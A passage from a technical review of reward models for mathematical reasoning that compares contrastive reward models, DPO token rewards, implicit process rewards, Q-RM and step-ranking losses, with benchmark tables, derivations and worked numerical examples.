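| Tokens saved | 25.5% | 55.6% |

The Q-values clearly contain information about correctness, but they added little accuracy beyond what the same model's ordinary rewards could provide. Voting among the five solutions with the highest ordinary rewards gives almost the same accuracy, 59.7% on MATH and 86.2% on GSM8K.

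Q-values might save computation because the policy could abandon a solution as soon as one turned negative. The savings in the table are calculated from finished solutions, as if the policy had stopped at that point. In use, the reward model would have to run alongside the policy, and here it is about the same size. If scoring a token took as much computation as writing one, total computation would fall by only 11% on MATH and would rise by 49% on GSM8K. Scoring is more efficient in practice, because a network can read many tokens at once but must write them one at a time. The real saving would depend on how often the system checked the Q-values.

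The filter was not very sensitive to the choice of goal state. When Nath and colleagues built the goal state from randomly chosen tokens of correct solutions instead of the final tokens, accuracy fell from 59.6% to 57.3% on MATH, still above ordinary voting, and from 86.0% to 85.9% on GSM8K. Building it from incorrect solutions made the filter worse.

The paper also presents the Q-values as a way to locate mistakes. In one problem, 20% of a dance class takes contemporary dance, 25% of the remaining students take jazz, and the rest take hip-hop. The Q-value drops where the solution adds 25% to 20%, which is wrong because the 25% applies only to the remaining students. In another problem, the Q-value drops where the solution multiplies the price of a dozen donuts by the number of donuts in a dozen.

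An appendix shows four such successes and two failures, in which the Q-values were noisy and did not identify the mistake. One failure was on a problem about a runner whose speed improves by 10%, and the other was on a problem about a driver who turns back and gets stuck in traffic. Nath and colleagues chose these examples by hand and did not count how often the first drop matches the first mistake, so the examples can't show how reliable the method is.

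### Training a policy on the scores

In the last mathematical test, CodeLlama was the policy, and Nath and colleagues trained it with PPO on each reward model's scores. The training problems were the 12,518 from GSM8K and MATH plus 37,297 from another dataset, MathQA. They also trained the policy by direct preference optimization on the preference pairs. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved:

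| Benchmark | Before training | Direct preference optimization | PPO, Bradley-Terry only | PPO, with contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.9 | 80.1 | 79.3 | 80.5 |
| MATH | 43.6 | 44.8 | 43.4 | 45.1 |
| algebra222 | 65.6 | 64.8 | 65.8 | 70.9 |
| GSM-Hard | 60.1 | 59.9 | 61.1 | 62.7 |
| ASDiv | 77.7 | 76.9 | 77.4 | 79.5 |
| MAWPS | 93.5 | 90.3 | 91.6 | 93.6 |
| SVAMP | 79.6 | 76.6 | 78.5 | 81.2 |

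The contrastive reward model produced a better policy than the Bradley-Terry model on all seven benchmarks, by an average of 1.7 points weighted by benchmark size. The scores are averages of four runs, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two PPO methods don't overlap on any benchmark. On MATH, the contrastive model's gain over the untrained policy was small, at 1.5 points. The Bradley-Terry model brought no gain there, which is consistent with its poor choices when selecting among 50 solutions.

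Direct preference optimization came within 0.4 points of the contrastive method on GSM8K and MATH but was 2.6 to 6.1 points behind on the other five benchmarks. Nath and colleagues take this as evidence that PPO with the contrastive reward model generalizes better. The extra MathQA problems could also have helped, because PPO trained on them but the preference pairs didn't include any.

PPO used the reward model's ordinary scores, and the paper leaves adding the Q-values to reinforcement learning for future work. The improvement is therefore evidence that the reward is better, not that step-by-step feedback is useful.

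The experiment also does not compare the learned reward with checking the answers directly, although GSM8K, MATH and MathQA all come with known answers. None of the tests covers problems without known answers, where a learned reward would be more useful.

Nath and colleagues then ran PPO for five episodes (passes through the problems) to see whether the policy would learn to earn high scores without solving more problems. Accuracy did not collapse with either reward model. The policy trained with the contrastive model was ahead on every benchmark after every episode, but its average lead shrank from 1.6 points after the first episode to 1.3 after the fifth. On MATH, the Bradley-Terry policy rose from 43.6% to 45.2%, about what the contrastive method reached after one episode in the main test, so some of the advantage may be faster learning. Each reward model was tested in only one run, and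 the low learning rate limited how far the policy could move toward exploiting the scores.

### What caused the gain

Nath and colleagues trained several variants of the reward model, which help to show what part of the method matters. The table gives the AUROC of each, with the five out-of-distribution benchmarks averaged:

| Variant | GSM8K | MATH | Other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry only | 0.805 | 0.618 | 0.797 |
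| Standard contrastive method | 0.852 | 0.708 | 0.835 |
| Goal states averaged over the batch | 0.835 | 0.707 | 0.818 |
| Goal states from the last tenth of a solution | 0.841 | 0.696 | 0.789 |
| Both tokens from the last tenth | 0.829 | 0.643 | 0.828 |
| Randomly sampled goal states | 0.801 | 0.626 | 0.767 |
| Several layers in the scalar head | 0.832 | 0.693 | 0.827 |

With randomly sampled goal states, nearly all of the gain on MATH disappeared, and the reward model did worse than the baseline on five of the seven benchmarks. Adding just any second loss therefore doesn't produce the benefit. It is less clear what exactly the random sampling removed, because one passage describes taking only the negative goal states from arbitrary solutions, possibly to other problems, while another describes sampling both positive and negative goal states at random. If only the negatives were random, the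 result shows the value of comparing solutions to the same problem, but if both were, it shows only that the loss needs meaningful pairs.

The gain on MATH also depended on the position of the tokens, falling from 0.090 to 0.025 when both tokens in each pair came from the last tenth of a solution. Training the hidden states in the middle of a solution seems to be important on MATH, where solutions tend to be longer, because the loss should have kept more of its benefit if it only helped by separating finished solutions. On the other five benchmarks, this variant kept most of the gain, so separating finished solutions could be enough to explain it there.

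The Q-value explanation fits less well with the result of taking the goal states, but not the first token, from the last tenth. The test-time goal state is an average of final tokens, so training with goals near the end should bring training and test goals closer together. Yet the average for the five out-of-distribution benchmarks fell below the baseline. Oddly, it recovered when the first token also came from the last tenth. This irregular pattern may just reflect differences between training runs.

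Nath and colleagues list a single random seed, 42, for training the mathematical reward models. The four PPO runs varied the policy's training but not the reward model, so their confidence intervals don't cover variation between reward-model training runs. On MATH, four separately trained variants scored between 0.693 and 0.708, which partly makes up for the missing repeats. But all four are compared with a single Bradley-Terry model that scored 0.618. If that run was unusually poor, every gain in the table is too large. The team also chose its final method by comparing variants on the test benchmarks, which slightly favors the chosen method.

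The correlation between Q-values and rewards stayed near 0.98 from 20% to 80% of the way through a GSM8K solution. A scalar head with several layers lowered the correlation to between 0.870 and 0.921 but kept most of the AUROC gain on MATH, so the reward can improve without closely matching the similarity to the goal state. The paper does not give the same correlation for the Bradley-Terry model, so the high correlation can't be attributed to the contrastive loss. The Bradley-Terry model's hidden states might also line up with the average correct solution, since its head has to give correct solutions high scores.

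The method also raised accuracy outside mathematics, from 68.2% to 70.5% for a Llama 3 8B reward model on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. Judgments of helpfulness have no clear equivalent of a step that ruins a solution, so this gain fits the idea that the contrastive loss improves the hidden states more generally.

Nath and colleagues compared their method only with the plain Bradley-Terry loss. Adding the classification terms from Eurus, or a contrastive loss such as SimCSE that doesn't use future tokens, might produce a similar gain. Training the same CodeLlama model several times with each of these losses would show whether pairing tokens with later ones helps more than the alternatives do.

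### Later work

Nobody appears to have published a replication of these mathematical results as of December 2026. The closest follow-up is the Countdown experiment by Shah and colleagues, in which feedback from a contrastive critic lowered the final success rate of both language models. They cite Nath and colleagues as a motivation, but their final critic takes sets of numbers as input instead of a language model's hidden states.

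Shah and colleagues first tried a design closer to the original method, fine-tuning small language models to compare a line of reasoning with a later line from the same solution. Models with 3 billion parameters were too slow for their purposes, and smaller ones learned hardly anything useful. They describe this abandoned design only briefly and give no accuracy figures, and the critics were smaller than the 7-billion-parameter model that Nath and colleagues used. The final critic helped Llama slightly in the first half of training, but Llama's success rate then fell behind. Shah and colleagues suggest that noisy feedback may help a weak policy and hold back a stronger one.

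*CLIPO* (Cui, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the contrastive loss to the policy instead of the reward model. It builds on reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. For each problem, the policy writes a group of solutions, and a small added layer turns each solution's average hidden state into a vector. The contrastive loss is lower when a correct solution's vector is more similar to that of another correct solution than to those of the rest of the group. A correct solution loses up to 0.5 points of reward if its vector doesn't resemble that of the other correct solution.

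Cui and colleagues match two different solutions, which makes shared variable names less useful as a shortcut than in the 2024 reward model of Nath and colleagues. They report consistent improvements over training on correct answers alone, whether the training data is GSM8K or MATH. Their method has no separate reward model, preference pairs or Q-values, so these improvements support using contrastive losses in mathematical training but don't test the reward model of Nath and colleagues.

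## Can preference pairs teach a Q-value for every token?

The contrastive method adds a second loss because the Bradley-Terry loss constrains only the score at the last token. Another family of methods keeps a single loss and computes each response's score from scores for its individual tokens, so every token gets a score even though the labels cover only whole responses. It is less clear whether those scores are Q-values, because many different sets of token scores give the same total.

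### Token rewards in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) scores a response by how much more likely the language model has become to write it:

r(response) = β log [π(response) / π_ref(response)]

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before training, and β is a constant that sets the scale. The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss on these scores. A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the logarithm splits into one term per token:

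r(token) = β log [π(token | text so far) / π_ref(token | text so far)]

Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises the probability of "180" at some point in the pencil problem from 0.5 to 0.8. That token's reward is 0.1 × log 1.6 = 0.047. A wrong token whose probability falls from 0.3 to 0.1 gets a reward of −0.110.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, work out what these terms mean. They consider the policy π* that best balances reward against the penalty for drifting from π_ref, and show that it satisfies

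β log [π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

where s is the text so far, a the next token, s′ the text with that token added, and V* the expected future reward minus future penalties. If only the finished answer earns a reward, then every earlier token's reward is the change in V*, which is an advantage. The model's logits, the raw scores that it converts into next-token probabilities, are likewise Q-values divided by β, apart from an offset at each position.

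Adding up the terms over a response cancels the intermediate values and leaves the total reward minus V* at the prompt. Both responses share the prompt, so that V* term cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss. The same algebra works for units larger than tokens. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) applies it to AI agents' actions and gets a Bradley-Terry model over summed step rewards.

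The derivation assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula applied to total reward, and that training has reached the optimal policy. Correct scores for every possible response would determine a single set of token rewards, because the probabilities at each position must add up to 1. But a training set contains only a tiny fraction of all responses, and on those the model can lower a wrong solution's score by making either the mistake or a correct word less likely.

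Rafailov and colleagues offer only examples as evidence that credit goes to the right tokens. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on summaries of Reddit posts, then altered a summary about a job offer so that the salary became 250k and the job a management position. The token rewards picked out both errors. A few examples can't establish how often this happens, and none of these involves mathematics. *Se-DPO* (2026) found that the tokens with the largest DPO rewards keep changing during training. The top 20% at earlier checkpoints had only limited overlap with the top 20% at the end.

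### Process rewards without step labels

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, extend the idea beyond DPO. They show that any loss will do, including classification of single solutions as correct or incorrect, as long as the score is the log-probability ratio. The running total of token rewards then serves as a Q-value:

q_t = r(token 1) + … + r(token t) = β log E[e^(r(response)/β)]

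The average E is over all the ways that π_ref might finish the response from token t.

This equation holds for any two language models, even untrained ones. It guarantees that the partial scores agree with the model's final scores, but those final scores could be wrong, especially for completions unlike any in the training data.

The average also gives more weight to high scores. As β grows, it approaches the ordinary average, and as β shrinks, it approaches the score of the best possible outcome. Yuan and colleagues used β = 0.05. If a correct solution scored exactly 1 and an incorrect one 0, the second step of the pencil problem, with a success rate of 0.85, would get a q of 0.99. The mistaken third step, with a success rate of 0.05, would still get 0.85. The q-values would rank the two steps correctly but differ by only 0.14, although the success rates differ by 0.80.

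Yuan and colleagues trained an 8B Llama model on eight solutions to each of about 33,000 problems. They used it for best-of-n selection on 500 MATH problems, with solutions from three language models and 4 to 64 samples per problem. Average accuracy was 50.4% with the DPO loss and 48.4% with the classification loss. Their version of Math-Shepherd, which labels steps by sampling many completions, reached 47.8% and needed about 39 times as much computation as the classification version.

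The untrained Llama model's own probabilities, used as rewards, already reached 45.8%. The main comparison also lacked an ordinary outcome reward model trained on the same solutions, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of scoring tokens.

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2025) uses these token rewards in reinforcement learning. Its method, PRIME, samples solutions, checks the final answers, and updates the policy and the reward model on the results. It adds the token rewards to the reward for a correct answer. PRIME trains the reward model by classification, so it needs no preference pairs, but it does need known answers.

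Starting from a 7B Qwen model, PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks after 240 steps, compared with 36.9% for training on correct answers alone. On the 500 MATH problems, it reached 78.2%, compared with 73.2%. The comparison at a single step is noisy, since PRIME's average was 36.5% at step 160, but PRIME stayed ahead in a run of 800 steps. It also needed only 40% as many steps to reach the same training reward, though each step took about 28% longer.

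Cui and colleagues found that the reward model had to be updated as the policy changed. When they trained one in advance and froze it, its accuracy fell steadily. A reward model trained once on a fixed set of preference pairs has the same weakness.

### Deriving the Q-function Reward Model

When the reward is a log-probability ratio, the same model has to both score text and write it, and these can conflict. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, the DPO model that was best at choosing solutions became much worse at writing them, and its accuracy on the 500 MATH problems fell from 45.2% to 25.8%. The model trained with KTO was the worst at choosing solutions, but its accuracy when writing them rose to 46.6%.

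*Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates scoring tokens from generating text, and its Q-function Reward Model (Q-RM) does only the scoring. Given the text so far, s, and a next token, a, Q-RM outputs a logit Z(s, a). Converting the logits at one position into probabilities gives what the paper calls a discriminative policy, φ.

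The derivation starts from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus to the reward for spreading probability over several tokens. The best policy in this setting gives each token a probability proportional to e^(Q*/β), and so

β log φ*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

The Bellman equation says that a token's Q-value is its immediate reward plus the value of the text that results:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + V*(s′)

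Substituting the second equation into the first gives the reward for one token:

r(s, a) = β log φ*(s, a) + V*(s) − V*(s′)

Chen and colleagues define a response's reward as the average over its T tokens, so that long responses have no automatic advantage. The values of neighboring positions cancel again, leaving

r(response) = average of β log φ* + V*(prompt) / T

DPO uses a sum, so its prompt term is the same for both responses and cancels. Here the prompt term depends on response length, so it does not fully cancel whenever the two responses differ in length.

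The next difficulty is log φ*, which equals Z minus the logarithm of a sum of e^Z over the whole vocabulary. Chen and colleagues split this normalizing term into the largest logit at that position plus a remainder. They prove that the remainder lies between zero and the entropy of φ*, which measures how widely φ* spreads its probability. If φ* nearly always has one clear favorite, the entropy is close to zero and they can drop the remainder. They then replace everything else, namely the largest logits and the leftover prompt term, with a single constant γ:

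loss = −log σ(β(Z̄_preferred − Z̄_rejected) − γ)

where Z̄ is the average logit of a response's tokens. They set β to 0.2 and γ to 2.

This is still the Bradley-Terry loss, with a fixed margin inside the sigmoid. It now compares averages of token logits instead of numbers computed from the last hidden state.

### The loss on two short answers

Suppose the question is how many legs three cats have, and the logits are as follows:

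| Answer | Tokens | Logits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 4, ×, 3, =, 12 | 14, 16, 15, 17, 18 | 16 |
| Rejected | 4, +, 3, =, 7, legs | 14, 2, 9, 12, 1, 10 | 8 |

The averages differ by 8, so the sigmoid's input is 0.2 × 8 − 2 = −0.4. The preference probability is 0.401 and the loss is 0.913. Without the offset, they would be 0.832 and 0.184. With an offset of 2, the averages must differ by 10 for the probability to reach one half.

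Averaging matters because the answers differ in length. If the rejected answer had six more tokens, each with a logit of 10, its total would rise from 48 to 108, above the preferred answer's 80, but its average would rise only from 8 to 9.

The gradient shows how labels on whole answers can produce scores for individual tokens. Each logit in the preferred answer gets an upward push of 0.024, and each logit in the rejected answer gets a downward push of 0.020. The first token is "4" in both answers and follows the same prompt, so its two pushes nearly cancel. The "×" gets only the upward push, and the "+" gets only the downward one. Over many pairs, logits rise for tokens that are more common in correct solutions and fall for tokens that are more common in incorrect ones.

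Averaging is a disadvantage in mathematics, where one token can ruin a long solution. If a single wrong token in a 300-token solution has a logit 15 points lower than a correct one would, the average falls by 0.05 and the input to the sigmoid changes by 0.01. In the five-token answer, the same drop would change the input by 0.6. The reward model can separate long solutions clearly only if many tokens after the mistake also score lower.

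### Training policies with Q-RM

Chen and colleagues sampled 108 answers to each problem from nine language models and paired correct answers with incorrect ones, which gave 45,364 pairs for GSM8K and 94,941 for MATH. They trained each reward model from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, then used that reward model to train a policy from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They tried both PPO and REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that changes each token's probability in proportion to its reward.

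The outcome reward model in this comparison used focal loss, not the plain Bradley-Terry loss. Another baseline, PGG-RM, is the closest relative of Q-RM. It also averages token scores, but first passes the logits through a fixed function. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the first try:

| Reward model | GSM8K, PPO | MATH, PPO | GSM8K, REINFORCE | MATH, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
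| None (starting policy) | 63.1 | 27.6 | 63.1 | 27.6 |
| Outcome reward model | 66.3 | 27.2 | 67.6 | 29.6 |
| Implicit process rewards | 66.1 | 27.9 | 65.6 | 27.8 |
| DPO token rewards | 68.7 | 27.4 | 68.5 | 26.6 |
| PGG-RM | 66.1 | 30.9 | 65.0 | 29.2 |
| Q-RM | 72.2 | 33.0 | 72.1 | 34.5 |

Q-RM beat the outcome model by an average of 5.85 points with PPO and 4.70 points with REINFORCE across the two benchmarks. These gaps are too large to come from the choice of test problems, although the mathematics results include no repeated training runs. With PPO, Q-RM also increased the share of MATH problems that the policy solved at least once in 16 tries from 55.5% to 64.2%.

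The outcome model did better with RLOO, however, which samples several answers to each problem and compares each one's reward with the average of the others. Using the outcome model's scores, RLOO averaged 50.3%, against 46.7% for PPO. Compared with that RLOO result, Q-RM's advantage shrinks to 2.3 points with PPO and 3.0 with REINFORCE.

PPO may have gained so little from the outcome model because Chen and colleagues discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per token in their PPO runs. An outcome model normally gives its reward at the last token, so fifty tokens earlier that reward would count for 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, of its full value. Most of the solution would get almost no feedback. Q-RM doesn't have this problem, because its logit for each token already represents the whole future return.

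The same issue affects the claim of faster training. Chen and colleagues report that the policy converged 12 times faster on GSM8K with Q-RM, in the sense that it needed about one twelfth of the training samples to match the accuracy PPO reached with the outcome model. That accuracy was only 3 points above the starting policy. On MATH, they report an 11-fold speedup over a process reward model trained on PRM800K, a set of human labels for individual solution steps, but that comparison changes the training data as well as the method.

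### Less accurate on pairs, better at training

Policies trained with Q-RM performed best, even though Q-RM ranked pairs less accurately than the outcome model and the DPO token rewards. On 787 held-out GSM8K pairs, both alternatives picked the correct solution more often. Both also scored higher than Q-RM in all four RewardBench categories. In reasoning, the outcome model scored 87.2, DPO 84.7 and Q-RM 82.2.

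The PPO settings could explain the outcome model's weak policies, but they don't explain DPO's as easily. Like Q-RM, DPO gives a reward at every token, and it ranks pairs better than Q-RM does. Policies trained on DPO's rewards were still 4.6 points worse than Q-RM's with PPO and 5.7 points worse with REINFORCE.

One plausible reason for the mismatch is that the pairs came from nine models of very different ability, so a reward model could often pick the right solution by recognizing a weaker model's style. That wouldn't help a single policy choose its next token. Pair accuracy also doesn't measure whether the rewards fall on the right tokens.

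Three reward models are too few to show that pair accuracy is unimportant in general. In Nath and colleagues' experiments, the reward model that ranked solutions better also trained the better policy. But the result from the three models does mean that a pairwise benchmark score alone is not enough to reject or recommend a reward model for training.

### How much of the derivation survives

Chen and colleagues discuss the assumption of near-zero entropy most. They measured an average entropy of about 0.078 per token on GSM8K solutions, but they used Llama-2-70B-Chat before any reward training, and the proof is about the optimal policy. In the maximum-entropy setting, the optimal policy splits its probability evenly between two equally good tokens, such as "so" and "thus", which gives an entropy of 0.69 at that position.

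Still, the assumption probably has little effect. With β = 0.2, dropping a remainder of 0.078 changes the input to the sigmoid by at most about 0.016. Even a remainder of 0.69 at every token of one response and at no token of the other would change it by only 0.14, far less than the offset of 2.

The constant offset is a more serious problem. It replaces the largest logits, but Chen and colleagues measured the difference between these and found that it varies from pair to pair. The offset also replaces the leftover prompt term, which should be zero when the two responses have equal length.

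Dropping the largest logits also removes the link between a token and its alternatives. Adding 5 to every logit at one position changes the Q-RM loss, even though it leaves the probabilities of φ unchanged. In the example, moving 3 points from "×" to "=" changes which token gets the credit but leaves the loss the same. The final loss therefore fits an ordinary Bradley-Terry model whose score is an average of unconstrained token scores. The token scores may resemble Q-values because the network uses the same weights for many overlapping solutions, but the derivation no longer guarantees it.

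The part of this error that depends only on the preceding text doesn't bias the policy's updates on average, though it can make them noisier. For unbiased updates, only the differences between the logits of the possible next tokens need to be correct. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a related risk that reinforcement learning uses Q-RM's scores as absolute returns, although Q-RM learns them from pairs as relative scores.

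A 70B reward model that scores every token a 3B model writes passes on a good deal of its own knowledge, whatever loss it was trained with. All the reward models in the table had 70B parameters, so size alone can't explain why Q-RM did best. But token-level feedback can transfer much more of that knowledge than one score per solution. A useful control would be to reward the policy with the untrained 70B model's logits, since Yuan and colleagues' untrained 8B model could already judge solutions fairly well.

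Chen and colleagues tested reward models and policies of equal size, using 8B Llama models for both and training with REINFORCE. Q-RM still outperformed the outcome model and DPO on both benchmarks. They nevertheless recommend large reward models, because judging single tokens is harder than judging whole solutions.

### Later tests of token rewards

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, tested Q-RM, DPO token rewards and PRIME again on four models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Three of the researchers had also worked on Q-RM, so the test isn't independent, but they were promoting a newer method and had no need to flatter the old one. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. GRPO, which compares several answers to each problem much as RLOO does, used checked answers and no learned reward:

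| Starting model | Before training | REINFORCE with Q-RM | PRIME | GRPO with checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.6 | 13.7 | 15.2 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.7 | 33.4 | 34.4 | 33.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.6 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.3 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 9.8 |

Without a 70B teacher, Q-RM never did better than checking the answers, and it brought no gain on the 3B Llama model. The algorithms differ, so the reward model may not be the only cause. PRIME beat GRPO on the two Qwen models but did worse on the two Llama models.

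Q-RM looked better at finding mistakes. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a reward model can locate the wrong step in a solution, it scored 38.2 with the smallest Qwen model, against 27.8 for DPO and 25.4 for the implicit rewards of Yuan and colleagues. It led by about 3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6 on the 3B Llama model, and was about level on the 1B model. In best-of-n, all three methods were within about 2 points. Keeping the reward separate from the probability of writing a token seems to help locate errors, even when it makes little difference to choosing finished solutions.

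Gao and colleagues argue that implicit rewards are weak because training constrains the total reward for a finished solution, while reinforcement learning uses the rewards for individual tokens. Their method still computes rewards from the log-probability ratio, but at every token it trains the average of the token rewards so far to predict whether the finished solution will be correct. If 85% of the sampled solutions that pass through a given point end correctly, the classification loss at that point is lowest when the predicted probability is 0.85, which is the Q-value. The version they used adds a margin and balances correct and incorrect solutions, so its scores are not exact probabilities.

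Combined with GRPO and checked answers, this method scored 16.3, 36.3, 4.7 and 9.9 with the four models in the table, each higher than GRPO alone. It is the most direct way to learn token values from final answers, and it trains on a label for each solution instead of preference pairs, with no Bradley-Terry term.

Even these values carry little information about single tokens. Gao and colleagues cut solutions to MATH problems at random points, tried the five most likely next tokens, and had the policy finish each of the 2,500 resulting texts once. The score for the text so far predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.64, but the change in score from adding the token had a correlation of only 0.02 with correctness. A weak correlation is to be expected, because a single completion is a noisy measure and most tokens don't determine the outcome. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) also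 questions the whole approach, arguing that researchers have pursued ever denser token rewards without first asking which units of text are meaningful to reward.

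## Should the Q-values of reasoning steps be ranked or predicted as numbers?

Whether a solution succeeds often depends on a whole step but rarely on a single token. Each step's Q-value can be estimated from sampled completions, without human labels. Several research groups train process reward models to rank the steps rather than predict their Q-values, because the estimates are noisy.

### Estimating the Q-value of a step

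*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes two ways to turn K completions into a label. A soft label is the share of completions that reach the correct answer. A hard label is 1 if any completion does and 0 otherwise.

The soft label is right on average, but any single estimate can be well off. Its standard error is √(Q(1 − Q)/K), or about 0.13 for a step with a Q-value of 0.85 and eight completions. With eight completions each, that step and one with a Q-value of 0.70 would be ranked in the wrong order 15% of the time and tied 19% of the time. A step with a Q-value of 0.05, like the mistake in the pencil problem, would almost never come out ahead of either. Sampling noise is therefore much more likely to misorder steps with similar Q-values than steps with very different ones.

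Hard labels can mark wrong steps as correct and sound steps as wrong. Math-Shepherd, the dataset behind many process reward models, labels a step correct if any completion succeeds, and labels every step after the first failure wrong. With eight completions, the mistake in the pencil problem would have a 34% chance of being labeled correct. On a hard problem, a sound step from which the policy succeeds only 10% of the time would have a 43% chance of being labeled wrong.

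More completions reduce this noise, although halving the standard error takes four times as many. The estimates still depend on the model that writes the completions. *SCAN* (2025) attributes most wrong step labels to the limits of that model, and concludes that a reward model trained on those labels only estimates the completion model's chance of success. A Q-value is that chance of success, so this is a fault only if the reward model is meant to judge whether steps are valid or to guide a different policy.

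Tree search spends the completions more selectively. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *rStar-Math*, use Monte Carlo tree search, in which each branch of the tree is a possible next step. The search follows a promising branch, samples new steps at its end, continues to a final answer, and then adds +1 or −1 to every step on the path, depending on whether the answer is correct. A step's Q-value is its average result, so 17 successes in 20 visits give 0.70 on this scale from −1 to 1. To choose a branch, the search picks the step with the highest value of

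Q(step) + c · √(ln(visits to parent) / visits to step)

where the second part favors steps with few visits. With c = 2, the setting in *rStar-Math*, and 16 visits to the parent, a step that averages 0.5 over eight visits gets 1.68. A step that averages 0 after one visit gets 3.33, so the search tries that one next.

By default, Guan and colleagues run 16 searches per problem and allow eight candidates at each step. The eight possible first steps therefore share 16 results, or two each on average, and a step with two visits can only have a Q-value of −1, 0 or 1. The search also visits unpromising steps least, so their estimates are the least reliable.

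### Fitting the numbers

If q is the estimated chance of success and p is the reward model's prediction, the two usual regression losses are

cross-entropy = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

squared error = (p − q)²

*From Static to Dynamic* (2025) is an example of predicting Q-values as numbers. It trains a reward model on about 200,000 solutions, using estimates from a search as targets.

Noise in q doesn't by itself bias either loss. If the network sees many similar steps with estimates scattered around 0.85, both losses are lowest when it predicts about 0.85. But a large network could memorize the individual estimates instead. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) raises this objection and proposes treating the label as a count of K successes in N attempts. A count keeps information that the ratio loses, since one success in two and 32 in 64 both give 0.5. Under the simplest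 loss for counts, 32 in 64 would weigh 32 times as much as one in two.

Squared error and cross-entropy also differ in how strongly they respond to a bad label, and which responds more depends on how the network produces its prediction. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) describes squared error as more sensitive to outlying labels, but the reverse can hold when the prediction comes from a sigmoid. If the model predicts 0.95 and an unlucky estimate sets the label to 0, the gradient with respect to the sigmoid's input is 0.95 for cross-entropy and only 0.09 for squared error.

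### Ranking the steps of one solution

Wendi Li and Yixuan Li avoid the numbers altogether. Their Process Q-value Model, from *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, needs to know only which steps are correct. It relies on a theorem about how Q-values must be ordered within a solution:

last wrong step < … < first wrong step ≪ start < first correct step < … < last correct step

Here "start" is the chance of success before any step, and ≪ means "far below". The theorem concerns an ideal policy. It assumes that, from a correct partial solution, the policy is much more likely to write a correct step than a wrong one. It also assumes that the policy is more likely to reach the right answer from a correct partial solution than from a wrong one.

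The proof treats the chance of success as an average over whether the next step is correct or wrong. After the first step of the pencil problem, the chance of 0.70 is an average of 0.85, if the second step is correct, and some lower number, if it is wrong. A correct second step therefore raises the Q-value from 0.70 to 0.85. By the same reasoning, each further wrong step after a mistake lowers the Q-value, because it removes a chance to recover. The gap in the middle is large because a good policy rarely makes mistakes, so its chance of success at the start is already close to its chance after a correct step.

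The proof's weak point is that it treats all correct partial solutions as equally promising. A valid substitution can turn an equation into one that the policy can't solve, which lowers the Q-value even though the step is correct. Li and Li checked the ordering with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in place of the ideal policy, using 256 solutions and 32 completions from each step. Success rates were generally above 50% after correct steps, rising as the solution went on, and generally below 15% after wrong steps. These are averages by position, so individual solutions may not follow the ordering.

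The training loss uses log-odds instead of probabilities, so a score of 0 means a 50% chance of success. Let q₁, q₂ and so on be the scores of the correct steps in order, let q₀ = 0 be a baseline for the start, and let C be the number of correct steps. The loss is

loss = −(1/C) Σ_t log [e^(q_t) / (e^(q_0) + … + e^(q_t) + Σ_w e^(w + ζ))]

where t runs from 0 to C, w runs over the scores of the wrong steps, and ζ is a margin. Each term is small when a correct step scores well above all earlier correct steps and above every wrong step by more than the margin. With only two items in the denominator and no margin, the fraction is the Bradley-Terry probability. The formula extends that model from pairs to lists, a generalization known as the Plackett-Luce model. What it compares is also different, because all the items are steps of a single solution. Training needs no preference pairs.

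Suppose a solution has two correct steps with scores of 1 and 2, followed by a wrong step with a score of −3. These scores correspond to success rates of 73%, 88% and 5%, close to those of the first three steps of the pencil problem.

| Term | ζ = 0 | ζ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline against the wrong step | 0.049 | 1.313 |
| First correct step against the baseline and the wrong step | 0.327 | 0.862 |
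| Second correct step against all the others | 0.412 | 0.627 |
| Loss (sum divided by 2) | 0.394 | 1.401 |

Without a margin, the wrong step is already so far down that training pushes on it with a weight of only 0.033. A margin of 4 raises the weight to 0.675. (The formula has three terms but divides by two, the number of correct steps. It is undefined for a solution whose first step is wrong, so an implementation has to handle that case separately.)

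The fixed baseline makes this partly a classification loss. If a solution has one wrong step, the first term is −log σ(−(w + ζ)), the loss for classifying that step as wrong with a margin ζ. If it has no wrong steps, the term for the first correct step is −log σ(q₁), the loss for classifying that step as correct. The loss therefore gives scores from different solutions a common reference point, as classification does. The scores need one because Li and Li rate each solution by its lowest-scoring step and then compare these minimums across solutions. The baseline also implies that every problem starts with a 50% chance of success, so the scores can't be accurate probabilities.

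One of the paper's examples is a solution to x = √(11 − 2x) + 4 that loses a minus sign in its fourth step. Converted to probabilities, the ranking model's scores for the first three steps are 42%, 49% and 48%, and its score for the fourth is 0.4%. The score from a process reward model trained by classification drops only from 85% to 63% there. The ranking model's score falls much more sharply at the mistake, but its scores for the correct steps are slightly below the baseline, and under the theorem they should be above it.

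### How much the ranking loss gained

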